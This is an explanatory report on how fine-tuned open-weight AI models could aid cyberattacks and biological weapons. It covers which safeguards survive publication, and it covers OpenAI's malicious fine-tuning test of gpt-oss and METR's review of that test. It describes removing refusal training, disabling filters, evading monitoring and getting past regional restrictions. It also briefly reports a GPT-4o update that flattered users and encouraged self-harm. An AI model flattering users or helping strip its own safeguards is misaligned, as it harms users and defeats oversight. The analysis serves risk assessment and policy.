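# Misuse of fine-tuned open-weight AI models for cyberattacks and biological weapons, and what rules on applications can and cannot do

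## What changes when a model's weights are published?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that anyone can download, run and change, because its developer has published its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The developer of a closed model doesn't publish the weights, and other people can use the model only through a service run by the developer or a partner. DeepSeek's R1, Meta's Llama 4 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 are open-weight models, while Anthropic's Claude models are closed. Both kinds can write software and answer questions about biology, so both could be of some use to a person planning a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Developers can do more to prevent this misuse when the model is closed.

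### Weights, running a model and fine-tuning

A general-purpose AI model is a network of simple processing units arranged in layers, and its weights are numbers that set the strength of the connections between those units. During training, a program gives the model an example, measures its mistake and adjusts the weights slightly, then repeats this for billions or trillions of examples. The weights hold whatever the model has learned about language, code or chemistry. The first stage of training, called pre-training, occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The finished weights are stored as files, which cost almost nothing to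 copy.

Running a model, which engineers call inference, means giving it an input and having a computer calculate the answer. This takes only a small fraction of the hardware used for training, though the largest open-weight models still need substantial hardware.

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on new data or tasks, at far lower cost than training one from scratch. A hospital supplier might fine-tune a general model on a large collection of X-ray images. Developers use fine-tuning to turn a pre-trained model into a helpful assistant and to teach it to decline harmful requests. Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model further for a different purpose. Researchers use the term malicious fine-tuning (MFT) when the aim is to make the model as useful as possible for causing harm. Some developers do this themselves as a test before releasing a model.

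A model is also only one part of what most people use. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and software that processes inputs and outputs. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the rest of the system is either withheld or released as optional software, which explains most of what happens to the safeguards.

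The press often calls open-weight models "open source", usually wrongly, since most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and code. Openness varies by degree: some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model through the company's own service without releasing the weights, while a few projects publish everything. The weights are what matter for misuse because, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary*, a person needs the data and code to reproduce a model but only the weights to repurpose it.

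### Which safeguards survive

A safeguard is any measure against misuse, whether the developer trains it into the model or places it around the model. Developers of closed models use several at once because each sometimes fails. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that, by the companies' own figures, attackers with ten tries at slipping hidden instructions past a leading model still succeeded about half the time in 2025. Combined safeguards help only while they are all in place, and publishing the weights removes most of them.

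Refusal training is the exception, because it is inside the weights. People (or other models) rate a model's answers, and fine-tuning then makes the preferred answers more likely, including polite refusals of dangerous requests. Developers also write their own attacks and train the model to withstand them. The effects of this training are copied with the weights, so a freshly downloaded model will usually refuse much of what its developer meant it to refuse. But Bengio and colleagues conclude that such refusals are much easier to remove when the weights are public. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) argues that safety training is the only mitigation that still applies after release, so the remaining risk depends largely on whether that training lasts. The framework has some authority because Z.ai, which publishes the weights of its own GLM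 models, wrote it with the safety organisation Concordia AI. Nobody has fully worked out how to make the training last, or how to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start.

One objection is that closed models share this weakness. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites experiments in which researchers weakened a closed model's refusals through the developer's paid fine-tuning service, and concludes that restricting open weights does not solve the underlying problem. The argument is right about refusals but less persuasive about other safeguards, because a company that sells fine-tuning can inspect the customer's training data, keep running its filters on the altered model and close the account.

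Input and output filters are programs separate from the model. An input filter checks a request before it reaches the model, and an output filter checks the answer before it reaches the user. Some developers publish their filters alongside the weights, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, call them trivial to disable for anyone who has the model. The filters therefore cannot stop a determined attacker who runs the model on their own machine. They still give an honest business that builds on the model a ready-made screen against accidents, and a careless or unskilled user may never get past them.

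Monitoring depends on where the model runs. Every request to a closed model passes through computers that the developer or a partner controls, so the company can keep records and look for patterns that no single request would reveal. When someone runs an open-weight model on private hardware, the developer gets no such record, cannot see misuse as it happens, and will struggle to trace it afterwards. If people use the model through a hosting company, the host can still monitor its own service. Tse and colleagues regard these hosts and the sites that distribute weights as the main means of control left after release. An attacker can avoid them by running the model elsewhere.

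Account bans also stop working once a model's weights are published, because people can run a downloaded model without an account. For closed models, bans matter a good deal. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked efforts to use its models for cyberattacks, surveillance and research that could have led to biological weapons, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026). In the same disclosure, Anthropic described at least five cases in which suspects had got round Claude's regional restrictions, as reported in TechSpot's *Anthropic says it blocked state-sponsored attempts to use Claude for bioweapons research* (2026). The fair comparison is therefore between an imperfect check and no check. Even a late ban interrupts the work and leaves the company with evidence of what the person was trying to do.

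### Publication cannot be undone

The last safeguard is withdrawing the model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. Casper and colleagues compare this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same company, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. If testers had found a similar fault in that model, OpenAI could have stopped offering the files, but it could not have withdrawn the copies people had already downloaded.

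Removing a model from Hugging Face or the code-sharing site GitHub still helps somewhat. Bengio and colleagues think that many casual users with bad intentions will give up when this happens. A motivated person will find a copy that someone has stored or uploaded elsewhere. These remaining copies also make flaws harder to fix. The developer of a closed model can fix a flaw for every user at once, while the developer of an open-weight model can only offer a new version and hope that people switch, which an attacker has every reason not to do.

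Licences do not replace the control that developers lose when they publish a model's weights. Many open-weight models have licences that forbid certain uses, and a company with lawyers will probably comply. But Özcan and colleagues cite the allegation that users in China used Meta's models for military purposes, which the licence explicitly prohibited.

A developer can therefore publish a closed model's weights later but cannot withdraw them once they are out, so it has to rely on precautions taken before release. Tse and colleagues argue that a developer should judge an open-weight model by the most that a well-resourced outsider could get it to do through fine-tuning, and should treat it as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed model. Filters and account checks may be what makes an ability tolerable in a closed model, and outsiders can run an open-weight model without them.

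Publishing weights also has benefits that a closed service cannot easily match. A clinic or a ministry can run the model on its own premises and keep sensitive records there, even without an internet connection. Users pay only for computing power. Small firms and universities can adapt a model they could never have afforded to train, for instance to a language that large companies neglect, and defenders of computer networks can inspect and adjust the tools they depend on. Some safety research also requires direct access to the weights. In *Our position on open-weights models* (2026), Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, whose company keeps its own weights closed, calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and rejects a ban on them. People disagree about how much a restriction would reduce these benefits.

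### Marginal risk

Whether a release is worth its dangers depends on its marginal risk, which is the harm it adds beyond what attackers can already cause with existing models, search engines and other tools. If a new model only repeats information that is easy to find elsewhere, its marginal risk is small, even if its answers look alarming on their own.

Uplift is the measured improvement in people's performance when they have a model's help, and its size depends on what the model is compared with. Suppose that three groups of 100 untrained volunteers attempt a harmless laboratory exercise. In the group with only a search engine, 10 people finish it, compared with 28 in the group using open-weight models already in circulation and 30 in the group using a new model. The new model's uplift would be 20 people in 100 over the search engine, but 2 in 100 over the models that anyone could already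 download. Both figures are correct, so a critic and the developer could accurately report different uplifts for the same model.

The example also shows how the idea can mislead. If four more developers each publish a model that adds another 2 successful volunteers, each can truthfully say that its own release changed little, yet the five releases together have raised the number who succeed from 28 to 38. Bengio and colleagues warn about this build-up. The choice of baseline can also mislead. Suppose a closed model would enable 40 volunteers to complete the exercise, but its safeguards stop most requests for help. A developer who then publishes an equally able open-weight model might claim to have added nothing because the ability already existed, but attackers can now use that ability without having to get past the safeguards. It would also be wrong to assume that those safeguards were perfect.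 A sound estimate has to be based on what an attacker could really have obtained the day before the release, and Tse and colleagues observe that most evaluations still make no systematic comparison with any baseline.

### Where a rule can act

Governments and companies have tried or proposed three kinds of rules to prevent harm from open-weight models. Some apply to the use of a model, some to a supplier that the attacker needs, and some to the release of the weights.

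An application-level rule governs a particular use of AI, or the firm or person using it that way. A law might forbid anyone to use an AI system to break into computers, or require a company that sells an AI laboratory assistant to check who its customers are. Much of the appeal of such rules is that they don't restrict the model itself, so clinics and universities can keep using it as before. However, someone must be held responsible, and with open-weight models it can be hard to determine who. One party may train the model, another modify it, a third host the modified version and a fourth use it to cause harm, perhaps in four different countries. Bengio and colleagues find it unclear who should be responsible for the harm in such a case.

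A chokepoint control is a check at a supplier the attacker cannot easily do without. The standard example is screening by companies that make DNA to order, which can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and ask who the buyer is before they produce anything. Cloud providers, which rent out the computing power to run or fine-tune a large model, are another possible chokepoint. These checks work the same way whichever model the attacker used, whether or not its refusals were intact. However, they only work if the attacker uses the supplier, and a person who already owns enough hardware does not need a cloud provider.

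Release control determines whether, when, to whom and after what tests a developer makes the weights available. It can be a company's own practice or a legal requirement, and release can happen in stages. When Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it cited the risk of misuse and first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings. It then offered broader access through its own service, and published the weights once the safety evaluations were complete. Release control applies before any copy exists, which is the last point at which the developer can still use every safeguard. It also affects every later user, harmless or not, and binds only the developers subject to it.

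Most people and firms will obey a sensible rule at any of these points. But an attacker will ignore the licence, may already have a copy of the weights, and will look for a supplier that does not check.

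## How could one modified model serve many attackers, and what limits them?

A skilled criminal can work on only a few targets at a time. Training an accomplice takes months or years, the accomplice may talk to the police, and a criminal who is arrested can no longer use the skill. A modified open-weight model spreads much more easily. Once one person or team has fine-tuned it, others can copy the files without understanding how it was done. All the copies can run at once, and arresting the person who made the first one has no effect on the rest.

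### One modification, many copies

Tse and colleagues sort the people who might misuse an open-weight model into four groups. Ordinary users leave the weights unchanged and rely on other people's tools. Skilled developers can fine-tune a model on a single machine with published methods. Professional teams can retrain the whole model and build other software around it, and well-resourced actors have money, data and computing power comparable to the original developer's. Tse and colleagues think the links between these groups matter more than any one group, because a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. Most users' inability to modify the model therefore offers little protection.

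Casper (2025) reports in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* that Hugging Face hosted about 7,000 models deliberately fine-tuned to lack safeguards. This is good evidence that modified models already circulate freely, but weaker evidence of danger, since a small model without safeguards may not help with anything serious.

Someone could also run a modified model on their own machines and sell access to it, so buyers would need neither hardware nor technical skill. But police know how to investigate a seller's customers, payments and network address, whereas someone who runs a downloaded copy on a private machine leaves much less evidence.

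Copying the files passes on only the skill that is in the model. Whoever runs a copy still has to choose a goal, notice the model's mistakes and act on its output. An expert will usually do all of this better than a novice with the same files.

### What a run costs

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, measured how well models could work their way through a simulated company network. Its July 2026 paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, gives the cost of attempts limited to 100 million tokens, the words and parts of words that a model reads and writes. A full run cost roughly $85 on the closed models Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, compared with an estimated $46 on the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. A budget of $1,000 would therefore buy 11 runs on Opus, 21 on GLM-5.2 or 840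 on DeepSeek V4-Pro.

DeepSeek's model was cheap to run on this network, but it made less progress than an older and weaker Claude model. AISI also compared costs on shorter tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. This comparison is fairer because every attempt succeeded, but it covers only tasks that the cheaper model could already do reliably, so we can't use it to infer the cost of a success on a harder task.

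These are all the developers' advertised prices, and AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so real costs may differ. An attacker who wanted privacy would probably pay more. A commercial host can charge each customer very little because it keeps its machines busy with many of them, but it can also see what they are doing. A person who buys or rents machines for one project pays for them even when they are idle.

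### When more copies help

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of completing a task in a single run, and each run is independent of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* runs succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, where *p* is the chance of success in one run. Ten runs therefore give about a 10% chance of at least one success, a hundred give 63%, and a thousand make it almost certain. At DeepSeek's advertised price, a thousand full runs would cost $1,190.

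Now suppose that the runs are not independent. There is a 1% chance that the model has the ability the task requires and every run succeeds, and a 99% chance that it lacks the ability and every run fails. One run still has a 1% chance of success, but a thousand runs together have the same 1% chance. If every copy fails at the same step, running more copies costs more money without making success more likely.

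Real models fall somewhere between these cases. Copies of a model have identical weights and so the same gaps in knowledge. However, the software that runs a model usually picks each token partly at random, so two copies given the same task may approach it differently. Copies aimed at different targets also face different conditions. A criminal who doesn't care which of a thousand companies pays can gain a lot from running copies in parallel, because some of those companies will have worse defences than others. Extra copies are less useful to someone who needs one particular thing to work and meets the same obstacle every time.

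AISI's tests show how hard it is to tell which case applies. The simulated network required 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until about step 11 and then stalled. That is an average over ten runs, so it doesn't prove that every copy would stop there. Even if all ten runs had stopped at the same step, the evidence would be weak, because a model with a 10% chance of getting past a step on each run would fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time. AISI also couldn't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked the hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan. A missing skill would probably stop every copy, but a model might lose track of a plan in one run and not in the next.

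A step that every copy of a model fails at limits attackers only until a human expert gets past it or a better model can do it. The solution can then spread as easily as the model did. Defenders have a similar advantage, since one repair to a widely used program can defeat every copy of the model that relied on the flaw.

### What copying does not provide

Hardware is the most obvious limit. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes of memory, while a top gaming graphics card has about 32. Smaller models run on a home computer but are generally less capable. Tse and colleagues note that the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to fine-tune and run for users, and conclude that the risk from these models lies mainly with well-resourced actors. This qualifies their point about sharing, because an ordinary user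 can download a modified copy of the largest model and still be unable to run it. The user could rent the machines, but that gives the cloud provider a chance to check who they are. This limit will probably weaken as small models improve and hardware gets cheaper.

Detection limits repeated attempts on the same target. Suppose each attempt on a network has a 1% chance of succeeding and a 2% chance of alerting the defenders, who then shut the attacker out. The attacker has only a one in three chance of succeeding before being shut out, however many copies of the model are available. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that did well there might do worse against a company with a competent security team, though many organisations don't have one. An attacker who spreads the attempts over thousands of networks also avoids much of the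 problem, unless the defenders warn each other.

The last limit is work that has to happen away from the computer. A criminal who breaks into a company's network still has to turn the access into money and keep the money. Someone trying to make a biological weapon needs materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill. More copies of a model may help that person plan or understand mistakes, but they can't supply these things, do the physical work or shorten the wait for results. The argument that one modified model could serve many attackers is therefore stronger for cyberattacks than for biological weapons.

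### How the limits differ between attackers

States are the least constrained attackers because they can pay for hardware and hire experts, and some already have their own offensive tools. The history of computer worms, programs that spread themselves from machine to machine, suggests how much those resources matter. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, from the AI policy research group GovAI, reports that better security has made major worm attacks much harder and that states carried out the recent ones. A shared open-weight model adds less to a state's abilities than to anyone else's, though it lets a state work without a foreign company watching. States hold back mostly because they fear retaliation or a weapon that spreads to their own side.

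GovAI also thinks many other actors would probably take advantage if AI lowered the barrier. Organised criminals seem the most likely to do so. They have money, can hire some technical skill, and usually care more about their total takings than about any one victim, so they are well placed to use many copies of a modified model. Their main difficulties are avoiding detection and collecting the proceeds. Most have little reason to want a biological weapon, which would bring enormous police attention and no obvious income.

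Terrorist groups are harder to judge. The Center for Strategic and International Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (2026) describes most of them as not very innovative, because new methods are costly and may fail. Guns and bombs remain the most common terrorist weapons. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* (2026) similarly finds that terrorists prefer tools that are cheap, reliable and easy to adapt, and that many feared AI threats are still hypothetical. If so, a group that could obtain a modified model might still choose familiar weapons.

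Some groups seem less cautious about AI itself. Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, interviewed former members of Boko Haram, an armed Islamist group based in Nigeria, who said they had begun using AI years earlier. Juelich reports that the group has made it part of both combat and daily operations. Former members' recollections are hard to check, and one group is not enough to show a trend. The recollections also don't really contradict the other two studies, since a chatbot is cheap and adaptable, and a group can use it to get better at familiar kinds of attack. CSIS likewise expects effects that are "cumulative rather than revolutionary". A biological weapon would be a much larger departure, and would require a laboratory and people able to work in it.

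Lone individuals face nearly all the limits at once. They have little money or hardware, and nobody to supply the skills they lack. A ready-made modified model could also make the most difference to them. *Dark Speculation* (2025) sets out an argument by Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, that the people who know how to make a biological weapon and the people who want to use one hardly overlap. AI could give the second group the skills of the first. If the argument is right, much of the world's protection so far has come from how few people have both the skill and the intent, and even a small improvement in novices' ability could matter because novices far outnumber experts. The argument assumes, though, that a model can teach practical skill as well as knowledge, and that the person will persist through a long and frustrating project. Lone individuals do have one advantage over groups,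 since they have no accomplices to inform on them.

### The Belfer Center's pre-mortem

In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has gone wrong and work backwards to the likely causes. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center on 15 October 2026, applies this method to a terrorist attack using cyber, biological or chemical means. Stephen Casper, who counted the modified models, and Juelich are among those who wrote it. The paper ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack may occur.

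Casper explained some of the reasoning to Pazzanese (2026) in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* The paper defines a major event as one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. These thresholds come from laws on advanced AI, some of which use similar figures to define a critical incident or risk. Casper expects that a very large attack will probably involve either an open-weight model or a leading closed model with poor safeguards.

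This forecast covers most of the models an attacker might use, and says only that a well-safeguarded closed model is an unlikely source. The part about open-weight models may also be hard to test, because investigators might never learn which model an attacker ran privately, or that the attacker used one. Still, the forecast is useful because it treats poor safeguards on a closed model as a danger comparable to open weights. Juelich cites a report of 18 November 2026 by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. GAO investigators got viable plans for terrorist attacks from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, so a would-be attacker may not need a modified model.

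The Belfer Center paper traces the danger to particular mistakes by developers, distributors and governments. For example, a developer might publish weights after testing only the version with its refusals intact, and a distributor might keep hosting copies that someone has openly altered to remove the refusals. Governments affect both how likely an attack is and how much damage it can do. Tse and colleagues argue that whether a model is acceptable to release depends on how well society could withstand its misuse at the time. They say stronger computer security and compulsory checks on DNA orders would help, and a government can start on both before the next model comes out.

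## How much more dangerous can fine-tuning make an open model?

A developer who tests a model only in the form it plans to publish learns how often the model refuses, which is a poor guide to what someone could do with it after retraining. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored about 0% on a set of written questions about biological threats because it always refused to answer. After OpenAI retrained a copy to be as useful as possible for harm, the copy beat the human experts' benchmark of about 20%.

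Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe how OpenAI made and tested that copy. (LLMs are large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.) Developers of earlier open-weight models had mostly reported how often the published version refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues argue that developers should instead measure the model after malicious fine-tuning, since that is the version a determined attacker would use. People did go on to alter gpt-oss. Hundreds of versions without safeguards have appeared since its release, according to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*

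The study dates from August 2025, so its scores are weak evidence about the best open-weight models of late 2026. It is still the main public example of how a developer can run such a test and use the results to support a decision to publish.

### How OpenAI set up the test

Under its Preparedness Framework, an internal rulebook for dangerous abilities, OpenAI rates a model High in biology if it can give novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI wanted to know whether malicious fine-tuning could bring gpt-oss-120b up to that level. It also wanted to know the marginal risk of the release, meaning how much it would add to what open-weight models already offered.

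Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training software, specialist data and more than a million dollars to spend on computing power. This attacker could not have built a model like gpt-oss from scratch, but could retrain it extensively. To simulate the attacker, the researchers used OpenAI's own training methods, which were among the best in the world. They made one version for biology tasks, with access to a web browser, and another for hacking exercises, and kept both private. The extra training also cut refusals of unsafe requests to almost zero without damaging the model's general ability.

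They compared the biology version with three open-weight models (DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking) and with o3, a closed OpenAI model. The o3 used in the biology tests also had no refusals, to approximate what an attacker might get by bypassing a closed model's safeguards. For hacking, o3 was the only comparison. OpenAI had already judged o3 below High, so if a retrained gpt-oss did no better than o3, it was presumably below High too.

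### What the retrained models could do

The table combines results from the study with expert benchmarks from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the technical description released with the models.

| Test | Human experts | Retrained gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written questions on biological threats | About 20% | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
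| Practical laboratory know-how, multiple choice | 80% for the experts' most common answers | 1 point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures | Median 42%, upper benchmark 54% | Lower | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% for an expert at the 80th percentile | Lower | Better than all three |
| Professional-level hacking challenges | Not measured | 3 points lower | Not compared |
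| Five simulated computer networks | Not measured | Both 0% without hints | Not compared |

The one-point lead over o3 on laboratory know-how means very little. The study used a nearly finished version of gpt-oss. The model card gives results for the published version, and there o3 has the highest score on that test too.

The biology version was good at answering questions but much worse at working out why an experiment had failed. On the error-finding test that used published procedures, every model OpenAI tested scored below the median of 19 scientists with doctorates. The other error-finding test used 52 procedures that scientists had written out from their own laboratory work and that nobody could look up online, and no model reached the benchmark set by 12 experts. The biology version had received extra training aimed at this weakness, so its failure is fairly good evidence that the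 weakness was hard to fix in 2025.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more biology tests. On average, the retrained gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing.

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and to the browser. The published weights therefore already contained much of the ability that fine-tuning revealed. This is partly reassuring, because a million dollars' worth of retraining did not take the model from mediocre to excellent at biology. But an attacker could have got a good part of the improvement without the specialist training. Larger models may behave differently. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that removing safeguards adds more dangerous ability as models get bigger.

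Asking the model the same biology question many times and taking its most common answer did not improve its scores, which fits with every copy of the model having the same gaps in knowledge.

### Why the hacking version barely improved

OpenAI used capture-the-flag challenges, hacking exercises in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden piece of text. It counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded in any of 12 attempts. Even so, the retrained version's improvement over the original was within the margin of error. The simulated networks were harder because a model had to plan and carry out a chain of steps, and no model got through any of them unaided.

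The original gpt-oss never refused these exercises, so fine-tuning had little refusal behavior to remove. Browsing helped the model make progress only 4% of the time. Most of its failures came from misjudging how long commands would take, mishandling its tools, or dropping a promising approach too soon, none of which is specific to computer security.

If that diagnosis is right, open-weight models should get better at hacking as they get better at long tasks in general, without anyone training them for harm. AISI's July 2026 results for GLM-5.2 are consistent with this, although AISI used a different network.

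Extra attempts helped more in hacking than in biology. OpenAI extrapolated from its results and estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve three quarters of them. A well-funded attacker could pay for that many attempts when privately searching a copy of software for flaws. On a company's live network, hundreds of failed attempts would probably expose the attacker.

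### What OpenAI concluded

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either field, even after this fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues add that the release might contribute a little new biological capability but would not significantly advance what open-weight models could do. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

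The abstract of the 2026 conference version of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* ends with a different claim, that the "net new harm" from the release is limited, which is harder to support than the original wording. The researchers measured how well models answered questions and solved exercises, and most of the biology tests were harmless stand-ins for steps an attacker would find difficult. A low score on a necessary step is good evidence that a model would give limited help, but a high score is weaker evidence of danger because the attacker would still have to do the work.

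### What METR could check

Before the release, OpenAI asked three outside parties to review its method: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang, and METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. METR published its account in October 2025.

OpenAI asked METR only for recommendations that concerned catastrophic risk, would improve the fine-tuning or add tests, and could be carried out within 14 business days. METR read an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data, and records of a retrained version of o4-mini, another OpenAI model, at work. The records were not of gpt-oss because OpenAI ran those experiments after receiving the reviewers' advice. METR did not assess gpt-oss's overall abilities or say whether OpenAI should release the model. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval.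 OpenAI had it remove a reference to an unpublished draft, though METR says its conclusions did not change.

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. In response, OpenAI corrected a version of the published-procedures test that had overstated performance and reran all the models. It also added biology training closer to that test, stated its assumptions about the attacker, and separated failures caused by refusal from failures caused by lack of ability. METR considers five of the urgent recommendations implemented and the sixth partly addressed. OpenAI adopted two of METR's six requests for additional tests. Across all the reviewers, OpenAI says it acted on 11 of 22 recommendations.

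OpenAI only partly addressed one recommendation, which was to publish clear criteria for High. It told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but did not disclose them or explain how it had chosen them. This matters because the argument relies on o3. According to METR, o3 was close to High and had beaten the expert benchmarks on three of OpenAI's four biology tests, falling short only on the test about errors in published procedures. The judgement that a model as good as o3 is still below High therefore depended heavily on one test.

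One recommendation was to drop that test from the criteria because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, saying that removing it would leave a major gap. Both o3 and gpt-oss also fell short on the new test of unpublished procedures, which makes the result more secure. Outsiders can now see roughly how the models scored, but they still cannot check the reasoning that led from those scores to "below High".

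Özcan and colleagues complain that OpenAI made its decision without external oversight. The complaint is a little unfair to the reviewers, who improved the tests. But none of them had the power to delay the release, and nobody outside OpenAI could apply its thresholds.

### How far the result can be stretched

The study covers one skilled team's attempt to make one model dangerous. The team's failure is evidence about the limit of the model's ability, but it does not prove where that limit is. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited and the software around the model fairly simple. Few attackers in 2025 could have done better than OpenAI's researchers. But the weights are still available, and anyone who retrains them in 2027 will have better methods and cheaper computing power than OpenAI had.

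METR points out another case that the study leaves out. A biology start-up with more resources than the attacker OpenAI imagined might retrain the model extensively for legitimate work and publish the new weights. An attacker with a small budget could then start from that version and benefit from the start-up's expensive training, so OpenAI's estimate of what one attacker could afford would no longer be relevant.

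Some of the errors make gpt-oss look more dangerous than it was. OpenAI lacked the capacity to retrain the competing open-weight models, so it compared a gpt-oss trained for harm with models that had no such training. In most of the biology tests, it also gave gpt-oss a browser but not the others. When it tested the published gpt-oss without browsing, an existing open-weight model scored at or near the same level on most tests. The claim that gpt-oss added little risk beyond existing open models in August 2025 is therefore better supported than the claim that it was safely below High.

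### A baseline that rises

A different weakness of the comparison with other open-weight models is that the marginal risk of gpt-oss can fall without any change to gpt-oss, because other companies raise the baseline. This happened during OpenAI's evaluation. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, then added Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 when Alibaba and Moonshot published them partway through. Both did well enough in biology to strengthen the case that gpt-oss would add little.

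OpenAI was right to count the new models, since an attacker could download them. But if every developer reasons this way, small increases add up from one release to the next, and measurement error can hide them. If a test cannot reliably detect differences of less than 4 points, five developers in turn could each publish a model 3 points better than the last and honestly report no clear advance. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could reach High without any single one standing out, so they say developers should also consider absolute risk. Their own margins of error were several points wide on some tests.

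The general ability of open-weight models has risen quickly. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, gpt-oss-120b scored 19% with tools. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (July 2026) listed the open-weight GLM-5.2 at 54.7%. These figures come from different companies and do not measure dangerous abilities, but a developer who compares a new model with GLM-5.2 is using a much stronger baseline than OpenAI did, which makes any added danger look smaller.

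A fixed threshold such as High is meant to prevent this drift, because whether a model reaches it doesn't depend on what else is available. But it restrains only the developers who adopt it. Once one company publishes a model above the threshold, every later developer can truthfully say that the ability is already public, so the least careful developer sets the baseline for the rest. Open models may have been close to the threshold even in 2025. That July, OpenAI began treating its closed product ChatGPT Agent as High in biology, and Casper and colleagues cite estimates that leading open-weight models trailed closed ones by 6 to 12 months.

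Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically check whether the combined effect of many releases should change the threshold. They also propose lighter testing for models well below the best closed ones. These recommendations are in tension, because as closed models improve, an open-weight model of a given ability falls further behind them and qualifies for less testing. Developers could also compare each new model with a fixed older one, such as the best open-weight model of August 2025. This would take little extra work and would show the total change as well as the most recent one.

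### Who has published a test since

Very few developers have followed OpenAI in reporting malicious fine-tuning tests done before a model's release. Casper and colleagues examined the documents for ten widely downloaded open-weight models as of October 2025, including Alibaba's Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Google's Gemma 3, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5. They knew of no leading open-weight model except OpenAI's gpt-oss whose developer had reported such tests. Özcan and colleagues note that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss without presenting a comparable evaluation. Either company may have tested its models privately.

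Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, is the clearest exception. It published the weights of Inkling and Inkling-Small in July 2026. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) reports a fine-tuning study meant to bring out the models' worst-case abilities. The company also had the research organisation FAR.AI test Inkling for help with hacking and with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The company concluded that publishing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. The *Inkling Model Card* and *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) mention versions with their refusals suppressed but give no scores for them, so readers have to take the conclusion on trust much more than they did with gpt-oss.

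Thinking Machines Lab goes a little further than OpenAI did in addressing the rising baseline. It calls a finding that a model does not advance dangerous capabilities "important but not sufficient", and says it also considered whether Inkling would make existing abilities easier to use. This is sensible because a model with the same score as its rivals could still help more attackers if it were easier to adapt or could interpret a photograph.

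Z.ai's position is less clear. In a framework written with Concordia AI, Z.ai calls worst-case fine-tuning tests a necessary step before publishing weights. In its account of GLM-5.3's staged release, the company describes evaluations by vetted security partners but doesn't say whether anyone retrained the model for harmful uses.

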